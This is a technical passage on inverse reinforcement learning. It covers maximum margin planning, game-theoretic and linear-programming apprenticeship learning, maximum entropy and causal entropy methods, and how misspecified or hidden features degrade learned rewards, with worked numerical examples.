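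Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, classify both feature matching and maximum margin planning as model-based methods, but the two have different guarantees. Feature matching's guarantee holds for every linear reward at once. Ratliff and colleagues regard this as a strong requirement, and they do not assume that the expert has a true reward. Their guarantee for maximum margin planning is about the loss, which measures how closely the learner's routes resemble the teacher's. Their method produces a single weight vector to plan with, whereas Abbeel and Ng's feature matching produces a list of policies or a mixture.

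### Planning routes from overhead images

In their first experiment, Ratliff and colleagues trained the method on a satellite image. The features were five classes of colour and blurred versions of them, which described what was near a cell as well as what was in it. After training on a single example route that followed a road, the planner followed roads in a part of the image it had not seen. After training on a single route that kept to the trees, it kept to the trees instead.

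The second experiment used laser measurements from a helicopter, including elevation, reflectivity and the local shape of the ground. In new areas, the learned routes often matched the teacher's. Where they differed, the learned routes still kept to the roads and avoided buildings and grass.

Ratliff and colleagues compared the routes from maximum margin planning with those from two simpler methods. The first was a classifier that predicted the teacher's next move. It was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its routes were poor. If errors were independent, a classifier with 85 per cent accuracy would get 20 moves in a row right only about 4 per cent of the time. In the second method, a trainer labelled regions of the map as low, medium or high cost, and a regression learned costs from the labels. The trainer had already seen the cost maps from maximum margin planning and tested several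 rounds of labels. The resulting maps looked reasonable, but the routes planned from them had a higher loss than those from maximum margin planning. The classifier's routes had a much higher loss than either.

The evidence consists mostly of typical routes and one plot of losses, and maximum margin planning was the only method of the three trained to reduce that loss. The comparison with hand labels is still informative, because the trainer supplied far more information than the demonstrations did. A cost map can look right to a person and still produce bad routes, since small differences in cost add up over many cells. Both experiments relied on features that the researchers had designed. A follow-up paper, *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, 2006), extended the method to add new features during training.

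## Choosing weights by the worst case and by maximum entropy

A learner that doesn't know the expert's weights can plan for the least favourable weights it might face. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, set this up as a game between the learner and an imaginary opponent. The learner chooses a policy, which may be mixed, and the opponent chooses weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. The learner's payoff is

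w·(μ(π) − μ_E),

the amount by which its policy beats the expert's under those weights. The opponent tries to make this as small as possible.

Once the learner has chosen a policy, the opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner compares worst with the expert. The payoff is then the smallest component of μ(π) − μ_E, so the most that the learner can guarantee is

v\* = max over π of min over i of [μᵢ(π) − μ_E,ᵢ].

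The value v\* is never negative, because copying the expert gives a difference of zero on every feature. The opponent could have chosen the true weights w\*, so a policy that achieves v\* is worth at least V(π_E) + v\*.

### Beating the expert when the signs are known

If the weights must be non-negative, the designer has to define every feature so that more of it is better, for example "not in a collision" instead of "collision". This extra information about which direction is better sometimes allows the learner to do better than the expert.

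In the three-option example, if the expert picks A or B with equal probability, its feature expectations are (4.5, 4.5). A learner that goes to C gets (5.4, 5.4), so it beats the expert by 0.9 under every weight vector the opponent can choose. No policy can guarantee a larger gain, because no policy's two feature expectations average more than 5.4. If Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm starts from A, it finds B next and then stops with an equal mixture of the two, which matches the expert's feature expectations exactly and therefore does no better than the expert.

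If the signs were unknown, going to C could be a mistake. An expert who dislikes both features equally, with weights (−0.5, −0.5), gets −4.5 from the coin toss and would get −5.4 from C. Syed and Schapire add a negated copy of any feature whose sign is in doubt. If every feature has a negated copy, any gain on a feature is a loss on its copy. The guaranteed gain v\* is then zero, and only a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations exactly achieves it. So the learner can outperform the expert because the designer knows the signs, and a wrong sign would lead the learner away from what the expert wants.

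### Multiplicative weights

There are too many deterministic policies to list, so Syed and Schapire approximate the solution with T rounds of repeated play, using a method that Freund and Schapire had developed for very large games. The weights start out equal, and each round has three steps:

1. Find an optimal policy for the reward w·φ(s).
2. Compute its feature expectations μ.
3. Multiply each weight wᵢ by β raised to the power gᵢ, where gᵢ = [(1 − γ)(μᵢ − μ_E,ᵢ) + 2]/4, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.

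Here β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), a number slightly below 1. Features lie between −1 and 1, which keeps gᵢ between 0 and 1. A feature on which the policy outperforms the expert has a larger gᵢ and loses weight relative to the others, so the next policy is chosen with more weight on the features where the learner is behind. The output is a mixed policy that follows one of the T policies, chosen at random with equal probability.

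Suppose the expert goes to A and T = 100. With equal weights the best option is C, which falls short of the expert by 3.6 on the first feature and exceeds it by 5.4 on the second. Each round in which the algorithm chooses C multiplies the ratio w₁/w₂ by about 1.025. After 17 rounds the ratio passes 3/2, A becomes the best option, and the weights stop changing because A matches the expert. The output goes to C with probability 0.17 and to A with probability 0.83, so its feature expectations are about (8.39, 0.92), compared with (9, 0) for the expert. With T = 10,000, the algorithm chooses C in 154 of the rounds, and the shortfall on the first feature drops from 0.61 to 0.06.

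Syed and Schapire prove that the mixed policy is worth at least V(π_E) + v\* − ε, with high probability, after

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²)

rounds, where ε′ = ε/3 if the policies, their feature expectations and the linear reward are all exact and the recordings are long enough for truncation not to matter. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k log k. For 64 features and ε(1 − γ) = 0.05, the new bound is about 67,000 rounds. That is lower than the published bound for Abbeel and Ng's loop (about 260,000) but higher than the 25,600 from the sharper argument given earlier, because the constants are larger. The logarithm matters more when there are many features. Going from 64 features to 2,304 multiplies the 25,600 by 36 but less than doubles the 67,000.

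The bound on the number of demonstrations also falls, from about 402,000 to about 57,000 for 64 features with the same tolerance and a 5 per cent chance of failure. When the weights sum to 1, errors in the feature expectations can change the value by no more than the largest error in any single feature, so it is enough for each error to be small. Syed and Schapire do not claim this reduction as an advantage because, after corresponding with Abbeel, they believe the same analysis applies to the projection algorithm.

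### Learning from bad drivers, or from none

The algorithm can run without an expert if μ_E is set to zero. The learner then maximises its smallest feature expectation, which in the three-option example means going to C. But this choice depends on where each feature's zero is set, as it did for Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cautious robot. Subtracting 1 from the first feature in every state lowers that feature's total by 10 for every policy, and the learner then chooses A, whose feature expectations are now (−1, 0). When there is an expert, the shift changes μ(π) and μ_E by the same amount, so it cancels in their difference.

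Syed and Schapire tested the algorithm in a driving simulator similar to Abbeel and Ng's, with three features that reward speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and ignored collisions. Another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
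| Projection algorithm | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection algorithm | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Multiplicative weights | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection algorithm reproduced both experts' faults. With the bad expert, multiplicative weights produced the same figures as with no expert, so the result seems to have been determined by the features rather than the demonstration.

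The result for the fast expert is better than the guarantee requires. The expert already drives at top speed, so no policy can beat it on the speed feature. This makes v\* zero, and the expert's own policy would satisfy the guarantee. But a multiplicative update never reduces a weight to zero. Every policy in the mixture is therefore optimal for a reward with a positive weight on avoiding collisions, which probably explains why collisions fell by half.

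### Solving the game with one linear program

Syed and colleagues later solved the whole game with a single linear program, which they call LPAL. Its unknowns are an occupancy measure x (the expected discounted visits to each state-action pair) and a number B, the gain that the learner can guarantee:

maximise B

subject to

B ≤ Σ φᵢ(s, a) x(s, a) − μ̂_E,ᵢ for every feature i,

Σₐ x(s, a) = D(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s,

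x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a.

The first sum, over all state-action pairs, is the learner's expectation for feature i. The last two lines are the flow constraints, so x converts directly into a single stationary policy rather than a mixture. If μ̂_E is within ε of μ_E on every feature, the policy's value is at least V(π_E) + v\* − 2ε.

For the expert who tosses a coin between A and B, let p_A, p_B and p_C, which sum to 1, be the learner's visits to choices A, B and C at the start. The feature constraints on the margin B are B ≤ 9p_A + 5.4p_C − 4.5 and B ≤ 9p_B + 5.4p_C − 4.5. The largest margin that satisfies both is B = 0.9, at p_C = 1.

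Syed and colleagues compared running times on grids like Abbeel and Ng's, where each feature indicates one region. They gave every algorithm the exact feature expectations of an optimal expert and measured how many seconds it took to reach 95 per cent of the expert's value, averaged over ten trials. Two versions of multiplicative weights solved the MDP in each round by standard methods, one with policy iteration and the other with value iteration.

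| Grid | Regions | LPAL | Multiplicative weights, policy iteration | Multiplicative weights, value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 8.6 | 35 | 61 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 11 | 1,402 | 2,321 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 589 | 1,470 | 1,874 |

LPAL's advantage is largest when there are many features, because the other two versions compute each feature's expectation separately in every round. On the largest grid with 64 features, the faster of the two took only about 2.5 times as long as LPAL. A third version, which solves a linear program in every round to produce a stationary policy, took 1,128 seconds with 2,304 regions and more than eight hours on the largest grid.

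LPAL did worse when the expert was poor. Syed and colleagues built three simulated drivers, each optimal for one of the features (speed, avoiding collisions or staying on the road) and mediocre on the other two. When the true reward was the one feature that the driver was best at, both methods matched the driver. They then averaged the values over 10,000 random weight vectors:

| Expert | Expert's value | LPAL | Multiplicative weights |
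|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

These averages are only useful for comparing the methods. The speed feature can total at most 10 and the others at most 5, so if the weights summed to 1 and averaged a third each, no policy could average more than about 6.7.

Syed and colleagues describe LPAL's weakness as a failure to break ties well. Suppose the expert goes to A, with (9, 0), and a fourth option D offers (9, 2.7). D is better than A whenever the second feature has any weight. But the smallest gain over the expert is zero for both, so LPAL may return either. Multiplicative weights would never choose A here, because the second feature always keeps some weight. The two methods have the same theoretical guarantee, but Syed and colleagues suspect that a stronger one holds for multiplicative weights.

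### The least committed distribution over paths

The opponent's weights do not estimate the expert's. In the 100-round example, they settled at about (0.605, 0.395) for an expert who goes to A. Any non-negative weights that sum to 1 explain that choice if w₁ is at least 0.6, and the algorithm stopped just inside this range because nothing moved the weights further.

Matching μ_E does not determine the learner's behaviour either. If C's features were (0.5, 0.5), an expert who always went to C would have feature expectations of (4.5, 4.5). A learner could match them by going to C, by tossing a coin between A and B, or by any mixture of these. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve this by choosing the distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among those that match. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

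H(P) = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ),

where the sum is over all paths τ. It is largest when every path is equally likely. In this example, the method chooses each of the three options with probability 1/3, since all of them are equally good at matching the expert.

Gleave and Toyer mention that maximum entropy also has a worst-case justification. Suppose the learner has to predict the expert's path, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the path the expert takes. An adversary chooses the expert's true distribution from all those consistent with the feature expectations. The maximum entropy distribution minimises the worst-case expected penalty. If the learner gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/3 each, its penalty is log 3 whatever the adversary does, while a learner that was certain of C would have an infinite penalty if the expert was tossing a coin between A and B. The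 disadvantage of maximum entropy is that the learner gives C a probability of only 1/3 even when the expert always goes there.

### Where the weights come from

When actions have certain outcomes, the form of the distribution follows from a short calculation. Let φ(τ) be the total of the features along path τ. Ziebart and colleagues use plain sums, but discounted sums work in the same way. The problem is to maximise H(P) subject to

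Σ P(τ)φ(τ) = μ_E and Σ P(τ) = 1.

The method of Lagrange multipliers adds each constraint to the objective with an unknown price. Calling the prices of the k matching constraints w and the price of the other constraint η gives

−Σ P(τ) log P(τ) + w·(Σ P(τ)φ(τ) − μ_E) + η(Σ P(τ) − 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero gives −log P(τ) − 1 + w·φ(τ) + η = 0, and therefore

P(τ) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·φ(τ)).

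The product w·φ(τ) is the reward of path τ under a linear reward with weights w. So the reward weights are the multipliers of the matching constraints, and the linear form of the reward follows from matching features and no longer has to be assumed. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.7 times as likely.

The same formula removes two of the ambiguities in classical inverse reinforcement learning. Zero weights no longer explain every expert, because they predict that all paths are equally likely. The scale of the weights also matters, since doubling them makes the predicted behaviour more consistent. But the formula still can't determine the weights along directions in which every path has the same feature total, because moving the weights in such a direction multiplies the numerator and Z(w) by the same factor.

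To fit the weights, the learner maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrated paths:

L(w) = w·μ̂_E − log Z(w).

The derivative of log Z(w) is Σ P(τ)φ(τ), the feature expectations of the model, which gives

∇L(w) = μ̂_E − μ(w).

If the expert collects more of a feature than the model does, the learner raises that feature's weight. At the maximum of L, the expert's and the model's feature expectations match, so the bound on the difference in value applies here too. The second derivatives of log Z form the covariance matrix of the path features, so L is concave, and gradient ascent with small enough steps cannot get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global.

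### An expert who varies and one who does not

In the original three-option example, suppose the expert goes to A, B and C with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so that μ_E = (4.95, 4.95). With zero weights, the model goes to each option with probability 1/3 and has feature expectations (4.8, 4.8). The gradient is (0.15, 0.15), and both weights rise. At the maximum,

exp(9w₁) : exp(9w₂) : exp(5.4w₁ + 5.4w₂) = 1 : 1 : 2.

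The first two terms are equal, so w₁ = w₂ = w. Comparing them with the third gives exp(1.8w) = 2, so w = (ln 2)/1.8 ≈ 0.385. The probabilities determine both weights exactly, whereas the inequalities for an optimal expert only restricted w₁/w₂ to a range.

If the expert always goes to C, the weights grow without limit, because the model's probability of C is below 1 for any finite w and increasing both weights always improves the fit. The same happens whenever μ_E is on the boundary of the set of feature expectations that the model can attain, because every path has a positive probability under the model. The maximum-entropy method therefore has no finite solution for a perfectly consistent expert, which is the simplest case for methods that assume optimality.

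In practice, the learner has only an estimate of μ_E and need not match it exactly. Ziebart and colleagues point out that allowing bounded error in the feature expectations is equivalent to penalizing the absolute values of the weights. With a tolerance of 0.1 per feature, the model for the expert who always goes to C only needs feature expectations of (5.3, 5.3). Weights of w₁ = w₂ ≈ 1.54 achieve this and give C a probability of 8/9. The size of the weights then depends on both the tolerance and the expert.

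Ziebart and colleagues criticise maximum margin planning for working poorly when no reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. This is common when people make mistakes. The maximum entropy model treats a mistake as a less likely choice, so it can fit an expert who sometimes goes to A without making A optimal.

### Computing the model's feature counts

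Computing μ(w) by listing paths is impossible in most problems. With four actions and 100 steps there are about 10⁶⁰ action sequences. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this with a backward pass and a forward pass. The backward pass starts with Z(s) = 1 for the states where paths can end and repeatedly computes

Z(s, a) = exp(R(s)) Σ P(s′ | s, a) Z(s′) and Z(s) = Σₐ Z(s, a).

When outcomes are certain, Z(s) is the sum of exp(reward) over all paths from s. The probability of taking action a in state s is Z(s, a)/Z(s). The forward pass starts from the initial state and uses these probabilities to compute the expected visits to each state at each step. Multiplying these visits by the features and summing gives μ(w). Each pass needs only one sweep through the transitions per time step.

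### Predicting taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to location data from 25 taxi drivers, recorded over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and about 900,000 actions, one for each way of continuing at a junction. Each trip ended at its own destination, but all trips shared one set of weights. The 22 features counted miles by road type, speed level and number of lanes, and turns by kind. After discarding trips that were too short, too noisy or too circular, they trained on 20 per cent of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403. To save time, they fitted the model to a limited set of reasonably good paths for each trip.

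Given the start and the destination, each method predicted a route:

| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based model, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based model, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
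| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The differences between maximum entropy and the other methods were statistically significant, but small for route matching. Predicting the fastest route matched 72 per cent of the distance, and maximum entropy beat the best of the other methods by about one percentage point. The gap in log-probability was more substantial, with maximum entropy giving the driver's actual route about 2.9 times the probability that the action-based model did, in a geometric average over trips.

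The action-based model, which earlier Bayesian methods had used, chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the reward of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. This makes a path's probability depend on where the junctions are. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first road. The action-based model gives those two routes probability 1/4 each and the third 1/2, while maximum entropy gives each 1/3. Ziebart and colleagues call the uneven split label bias, after a similar problem in language processing, and note that it can make the best route less likely than a worse one. But equal probabilities are not always realistic. If the two routes that share a road differ only in which side of a small square they take, most drivers would probably think of them as one route.

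Because the model gives probabilities, it can also infer where a driver is going. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a destination is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by

Σ exp(reward of each path from here to the destination) / Σ exp(reward of each path from the start to the destination).

If the trip so far has been a wasteful way to reach a destination, the numerator is small compared with the denominator. A taxi that has gone west is therefore unlikely to be heading for a destination in the east. Maximum margin planning can predict a route, but it cannot infer how likely each destination is from a partial trip, because it does not assign probabilities to routes.

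### When actions have random outcomes

A road network is nearly deterministic, since a driver who chooses to turn left almost always does. For settings with random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that multiplies exp(w·φ(τ)) by the probabilities of the transitions along the path. Gleave and Toyer explain that this can lead to risk-seeking behaviour, because the model treats lucky outcomes as partly the agent's choice.

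Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a gamble gives 3 or −100 with equal probability. The approximation gives the safe path a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.7, the lucky path ½e³ ≈ 10.0 and the unlucky path almost nothing. The paths that start with the gamble therefore have a total probability of about 79 per cent, although the gamble's average reward is −48.5. No policy can produce this distribution of paths, because the gamble loses half the time.

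Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by changing which entropy the learner maximises. The entropy of whole paths includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable outcomes. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what the agent knows when it makes them:

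H(π) = E[ −Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

Maximising this subject to the same matching constraints gives a policy that satisfies

Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a),

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

These are the usual equations for an optimal policy, except that V(s) is a "soft" maximum of the Q values. For two actions, V is 5.007 if their Q values are 5 and 0, and 5.69 if both are 5, because a second equally good action adds log 2. The average over s′ is now outside the exponential, so a bad outcome lowers Q in proportion to its probability. In the gambling example, Q is 1 for the safe action and −48.5 for the gamble, so the probability of gambling is about e⁻⁴⁹·⁵, or practically zero.

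The learner alternates between solving these equations and changing the weights by a small multiple of μ_E − μ(π). Gleave and Toyer show that when the reward is linear, this procedure is the same as maximising the likelihood of the expert's actions, with later actions discounted. They also show that it reduces to the original method when outcomes are certain and the start is fixed. The learner can also maximise the likelihood for nonlinear rewards such as neural networks, but the feature-matching argument no longer applies.

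### Large populations

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013), in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, also used causal entropy to compute equilibrium strategies in games that unfold over time. A recent extension covers mean-field games, which model very large populations where each agent responds to the population's distribution over states. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, assume that the demonstrations come from an equilibrium, where each agent's policy is optimal given the population's distribution and those policies keep that distribution the same. The objective is the long-run average reward per step, without discounting.

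In Alkır and colleagues' linear version, the features can depend on the population as well as on the agent's own state and action. The learner maximises causal entropy subject to matching the expert's average features and keeping the expert's population distribution unchanged. They prove that any solution is an equilibrium, because it has the same average features as the expert and so earns the same reward given that population. The expert's reward was already the highest possible.

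The problem has a concave objective and linear constraints when it is written in terms of occupancy measures. The optimal multipliers minimise a convex function, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials minus a linear term. Its gradient with respect to the feature weights is again the difference between the model's feature expectations and the expert's. Alkır and colleagues bound how quickly this gradient can change, which justifies gradient descent with a fixed step size. They also show that the function is strongly convex on every bounded region if redundant directions are removed and the features and transitions vary enough.

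That does not rule out the possibility that the best weights lie outside every bounded region. The weights can grow without limit, as they do for the expert who always goes to C, because the fitted distribution gives every action a positive probability, while an optimal expert never takes a strictly worse action. The recovered policies closely matched the expert's in numerical examples of malware spreading through a network and of consumer choice. The consumer choice example used a more flexible reward than a finite weighted sum. The theory assumes that the expert's feature averages and population distribution are known, so it does not cover the error from estimating them.

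## Rewards that the chosen features cannot express

The expert's reward may not be a weighted sum of the chosen features, either because features interact or because some are missing, and these two problems have different remedies.

Features interact when the importance of one depends on the level of another. A driver may care a lot about following distance at high speed and very little in a traffic jam, but a weighted sum gives each metre the same weight in both. A feature is missing when the list omits something the driver cares about, such as ice on the road. If the only problem is an interaction, states with the same feature values still have the same true reward, so some function of the features gives that reward even though no weighted sum does. If a feature is missing, two states with the same feature values can have different true rewards, and then no function of the features can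 assign the correct reward to both.

### Features that matter only together

Suppose that the expert needs both features at once, as someone needs both a left shoe and a right shoe, so that the true reward is

R(s) = min(φ₁(s), φ₂(s)).

If φ(C) in the three-option example changes to (c, c), while φ(A) = (1, 0) and φ(B) = (0, 1) stay the same, A and B are now worth 0 and C is worth 9c. The expert therefore chooses C for any positive c.

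At c = 0.5, a learner can match the expert's feature expectations by tossing a coin at the start to choose between A and B, but it then earns 0 while the expert earns 4.5. On average it collects as much of each feature as the expert, but it never collects both together. Inferring weights doesn't help, because C is at least as good as A only if w₂ ≥ w₁, and at least as good as B only if w₁ ≥ w₂. The weights must therefore be equal, which makes all three options tie.

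At c = 0.4, the inequalities become w₂ ≥ 1.5w₁ and w₁ ≥ 1.5w₂. Together they imply w₁ ≥ 2.25w₁, so w₁ cannot be positive, and neither can w₂. The only nonzero linear explanation of going to C is that the expert dislikes both features and picks the option with the least of them in total. Now suppose that a new option appears, with features (0.9, 0.9):

| Option | Features | Value to the expert | Value under w = (−1, −1) |
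|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0 | −9 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | −9 |
| C | (0.4, 0.4) | 3.6 | −7.2 |
| New | (0.9, 0.9) | 8.1 | −16.2 |

The new option is the expert's favourite, and every nonzero weight vector that explains the original choice ranks it last.

A learner that only imitates the expert can still succeed at c = 0.4 when choosing among the original three options, because only going to C gives feature expectations of exactly (3.6, 3.6). But a near match is not enough, since the coin toss is only 1.27 away from the expert's feature expectations and earns nothing.

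There is no such warning at the original value, c = 0.6. Choosing C then implies two positive weights of similar size, which seem to describe this expert reasonably well. But with equal weights, the learner would prefer an option with features (1, 0.3) to C, because its features sum to 1.3 and C's sum to 1.2. The expert would still prefer C, since 0.3 is less than 0.6.

The same difficulty arises whenever someone chooses between several objectives by weighting them. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option is better on one objective without being worse on another. At c = 0.4, C is Pareto-optimal among the three options, but every positive weighting selects A or B. Under any weights, the better of A and B is worth at least their average, which has feature expectations (4.5, 4.5), higher than C's (3.6, 3.6) on both features. So even a learner that has all the relevant features with the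 right signs selects an option that is worthless to this expert.

Nonlinear functions do not have this limitation. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that every Pareto-optimal point of a closed and bounded set is the unique maximizer, over that set, of some continuous function that increases in every attribute. For C, one such function is min(φ₁, φ₂) + 0.01(φ₁ + φ₂), which equals 0.408 at C and 0.01 at both A and B.

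### How much a residual can cost

The reward can always be written as a weighted sum plus whatever the sum misses, called the residual:

R(s) = w\*·φ(s) + ε(s).

Let ‖ε‖∞ be the largest absolute value of the residual in any state. The value of a policy is then

V(π) = w\*·μ(π) + E[ ε(s₀) + γε(s₁) + γ²ε(s₂) + … ].

The second term lies between −‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ) and ‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ), because the discounted number of steps is 1/(1 − γ). In the worst case it is as high as possible for the expert and as low as possible for the learner. If w\* has length at most 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality covers the rest:

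|V(π_E) − V(π)| ≤ ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖₂ + 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ).

More iterations and more demonstrations can reduce the first term on the right, which is the matching error, but they do not affect the second term.

Abbeel and Ng state this result without proof. They call it a "graceful degradation of performance" and give the extra loss as O(‖ε‖∞). The omitted constant is 2/(1 − γ), or 200 when γ = 0.99. But values also grow with 1/(1 − γ), so if rewards lie between −1 and 1, a residual of 0.01 adds a loss of at most 2 per cent of the largest possible value. The extra loss is small when the residual is small everywhere, but demonstrations alone do not show whether it is.

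The bound holds for every way of splitting the reward, so we can choose the w\* that leaves the smallest residual. At c = 0.5, C's features are the average of A's and B's, so any weighted sum gives C the average of the rewards it gives A and B. C's true reward is 0.5 higher than the average of A's and B's true rewards. The best fit spreads this error evenly, with weights (0.25, 0.25) and residuals of +0.25 at C and −0.25 at A and B. The residual at the start is zero, so only the 9 discounted steps after it count. The bound is 2 × 0.25 × 9 = 4.5, which equals the coin-tossing learner's loss.

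The loss due to the residual is the sum over states of ε(s) multiplied by the difference between the expert's and the learner's discounted visits. A large residual therefore matters in states where one of them spends much more time than the other, but has no effect in states that both visit equally often.

The weights that fit the reward best may not explain the expert's behaviour. At c = 0.4, the best-fitting weights are about (0.22, 0.22), with a largest residual of about 0.22. Under these weights A is worth 2 and C only 1.6, so a learner that assumes the expert is optimal rejects them. It accepts only zero or negative weights, all of which give an error of at least 0.4 in the reward at C.

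### Adding products of features

A linear reward can capture an interaction between features if the interaction is added as a feature of its own. With φ₃ = φ₁φ₂, the three options have features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (c, c, c²), and the weights (0, 0, 1/c) reproduce their true rewards exactly. At c = 0.5, going to C has feature expectations (4.5, 4.5, 2.25) and the coin toss has (4.5, 4.5, 0), so the coin toss no longer matches the expert's feature expectations.

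This works for these three options, but a product can rank options differently from a minimum. An option with features (1, 0.3) has a higher product than C (0.3 versus 0.25) but a lower minimum (0.3 versus 0.5). For features that are always 0 or 1, the product and the minimum are equal, so products can express "both at once" exactly.

Adding products of features lengthens the feature list, which raises Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of demonstrations. The driving simulator's 15 features form 105 pairs, so adding the product of every pair gives 120 features. The bound grows in proportion to k log(2k/δ). For δ = 0.05, going from 15 to 120 features multiplies it by about 10.6. With ε(1 − γ) = 0.05, the bound rises from about 77,000 trajectories to about 814,000. Adding the products of three features as well would give 575 features and multiply the 15-feature bound by about 60.

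A designer who knows what the features mean can avoid some of this increase. The car is in only one position at a time, and the nearest car is at only one distance, so 55 of the 105 products are always zero. The other 50 each combine a position with a distance, and would allow the reward for a collision in the right lane to differ from the reward for one on the verge. Adding only these 50 to the original 15 gives 65 features and multiplies the bound by about 5.3.

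Each extra feature also adds a weight that the demonstrations must determine. At c = 0.4, the weights (−1, −1, 0) still explain why the expert goes to C, so adding the product makes a better explanation available without ruling out the bad one. The weights of length 1 with the largest margin are about (−0.47, −0.47, 0.75), which combine the two explanations. They narrowly rank the new option (0.9, 0.9) first, but they rank an option with features (0.7, 0.7) below C, although the expert would much prefer it to C.

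Abbeel and Ng left nonlinear rewards and the automatic construction of features as open problems, and later methods learn features from data.

### Features the learner cannot see

Products of existing features can't supply information that was never measured. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies a teacher and a learner who observe different features. The teacher's reward is w\*·φ(s), with w\* scaled to length 1. The learner sees only Mφ(s), where M is a matrix that may drop some features or combine several into one. In driving, the teacher might notice that a pedestrian looks distracted, while the learner is a car with only distance sensors and cameras.

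A direction v in feature space is invisible to the learner if Mv = 0. Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk as

ρ = the maximum of w\*·v over invisible v of length at most 1.

The teaching risk ρ is the length of the part of w\* that lies in invisible directions. If M only drops some features, ρ is the square root of the sum of their squared weights. The risk ranges from 0, when the learner misses nothing that affects the reward, to 1, when it misses everything that does. A missing product of features counts as a missing feature. For example, if the true features are φ₁, φ₂ and φ₁φ₂ and only the product has a nonzero weight, a learner that sees only φ₁ and φ₂ has a teaching risk of 1.

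Their Theorem 1 bounds the learner's loss. Suppose that the learner matches the teacher to within ε on what it can see, so that ‖M(μ_E − μ(π))‖₂ < ε. Then

|V(π_E) − V(π)| < ε/σ + ρ·D,

where D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. The number σ is the smallest factor by which M stretches a vector at right angles to all the invisible directions, and it equals 1 if M only drops features.

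To prove this, we split the difference μ_E − μ(π) into an invisible part v and a part u perpendicular to every invisible direction. Since Mv = 0, the learner's matching error is the length of Mu, so u has length less than ε/σ. The weights have length 1, so u contributes less than ε/σ to the difference in value. The invisible part v has length at most D, so by the definition of ρ it contributes at most ρ·D.

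Haug and colleagues illustrate the danger with a row of five cells. The agent starts in a random cell and must move left or right at every step. Before scaling, the rewards from left to right are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Each cell has its own indicator feature, but the learner sees only the middle cell's. That cell has reward zero, so the teaching risk is 1.

The best policy goes right and then alternates between the last two cells. Its mirror image goes left and alternates between the first two. They visit the middle cell equally often, so the learner can't distinguish them. With γ = 0.9 and unscaled rewards, the first policy has a value of about 6.2 and the second about −6.2, the lowest possible.

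A teacher who knows what the learner can see may get a better result by demonstrating a policy with a lower reward. Haug and colleagues suggest going to the middle cell and then alternating between it and the cell on its right. This policy earns only about 2.1, but it visits the middle cell as often as possible. Any policy that matches it on what the learner can see must also keep returning to the middle, so the learner earns at least about −2.1.

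They then tested the theory on 20 by 20 grids divided into 100 regions, with one feature per region and random reward weights. Each learner saw between 1 and 100 random combinations of the features and used Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm to match an optimal teacher. The learners' performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, which supports using ρ as a measure of risk. But many learners did well even when ρ was fairly large, so the bound is very conservative. If the invisible directions are random, the average of ρ² is the fraction of directions the learner cannot see, so a learner that sees 75 of 100 directions still has a typical risk of about 0.5. Learners also did better with less discounting. Haug and colleagues explain that a patient learner only needs to know where one rewarding region is, even if it is far away.

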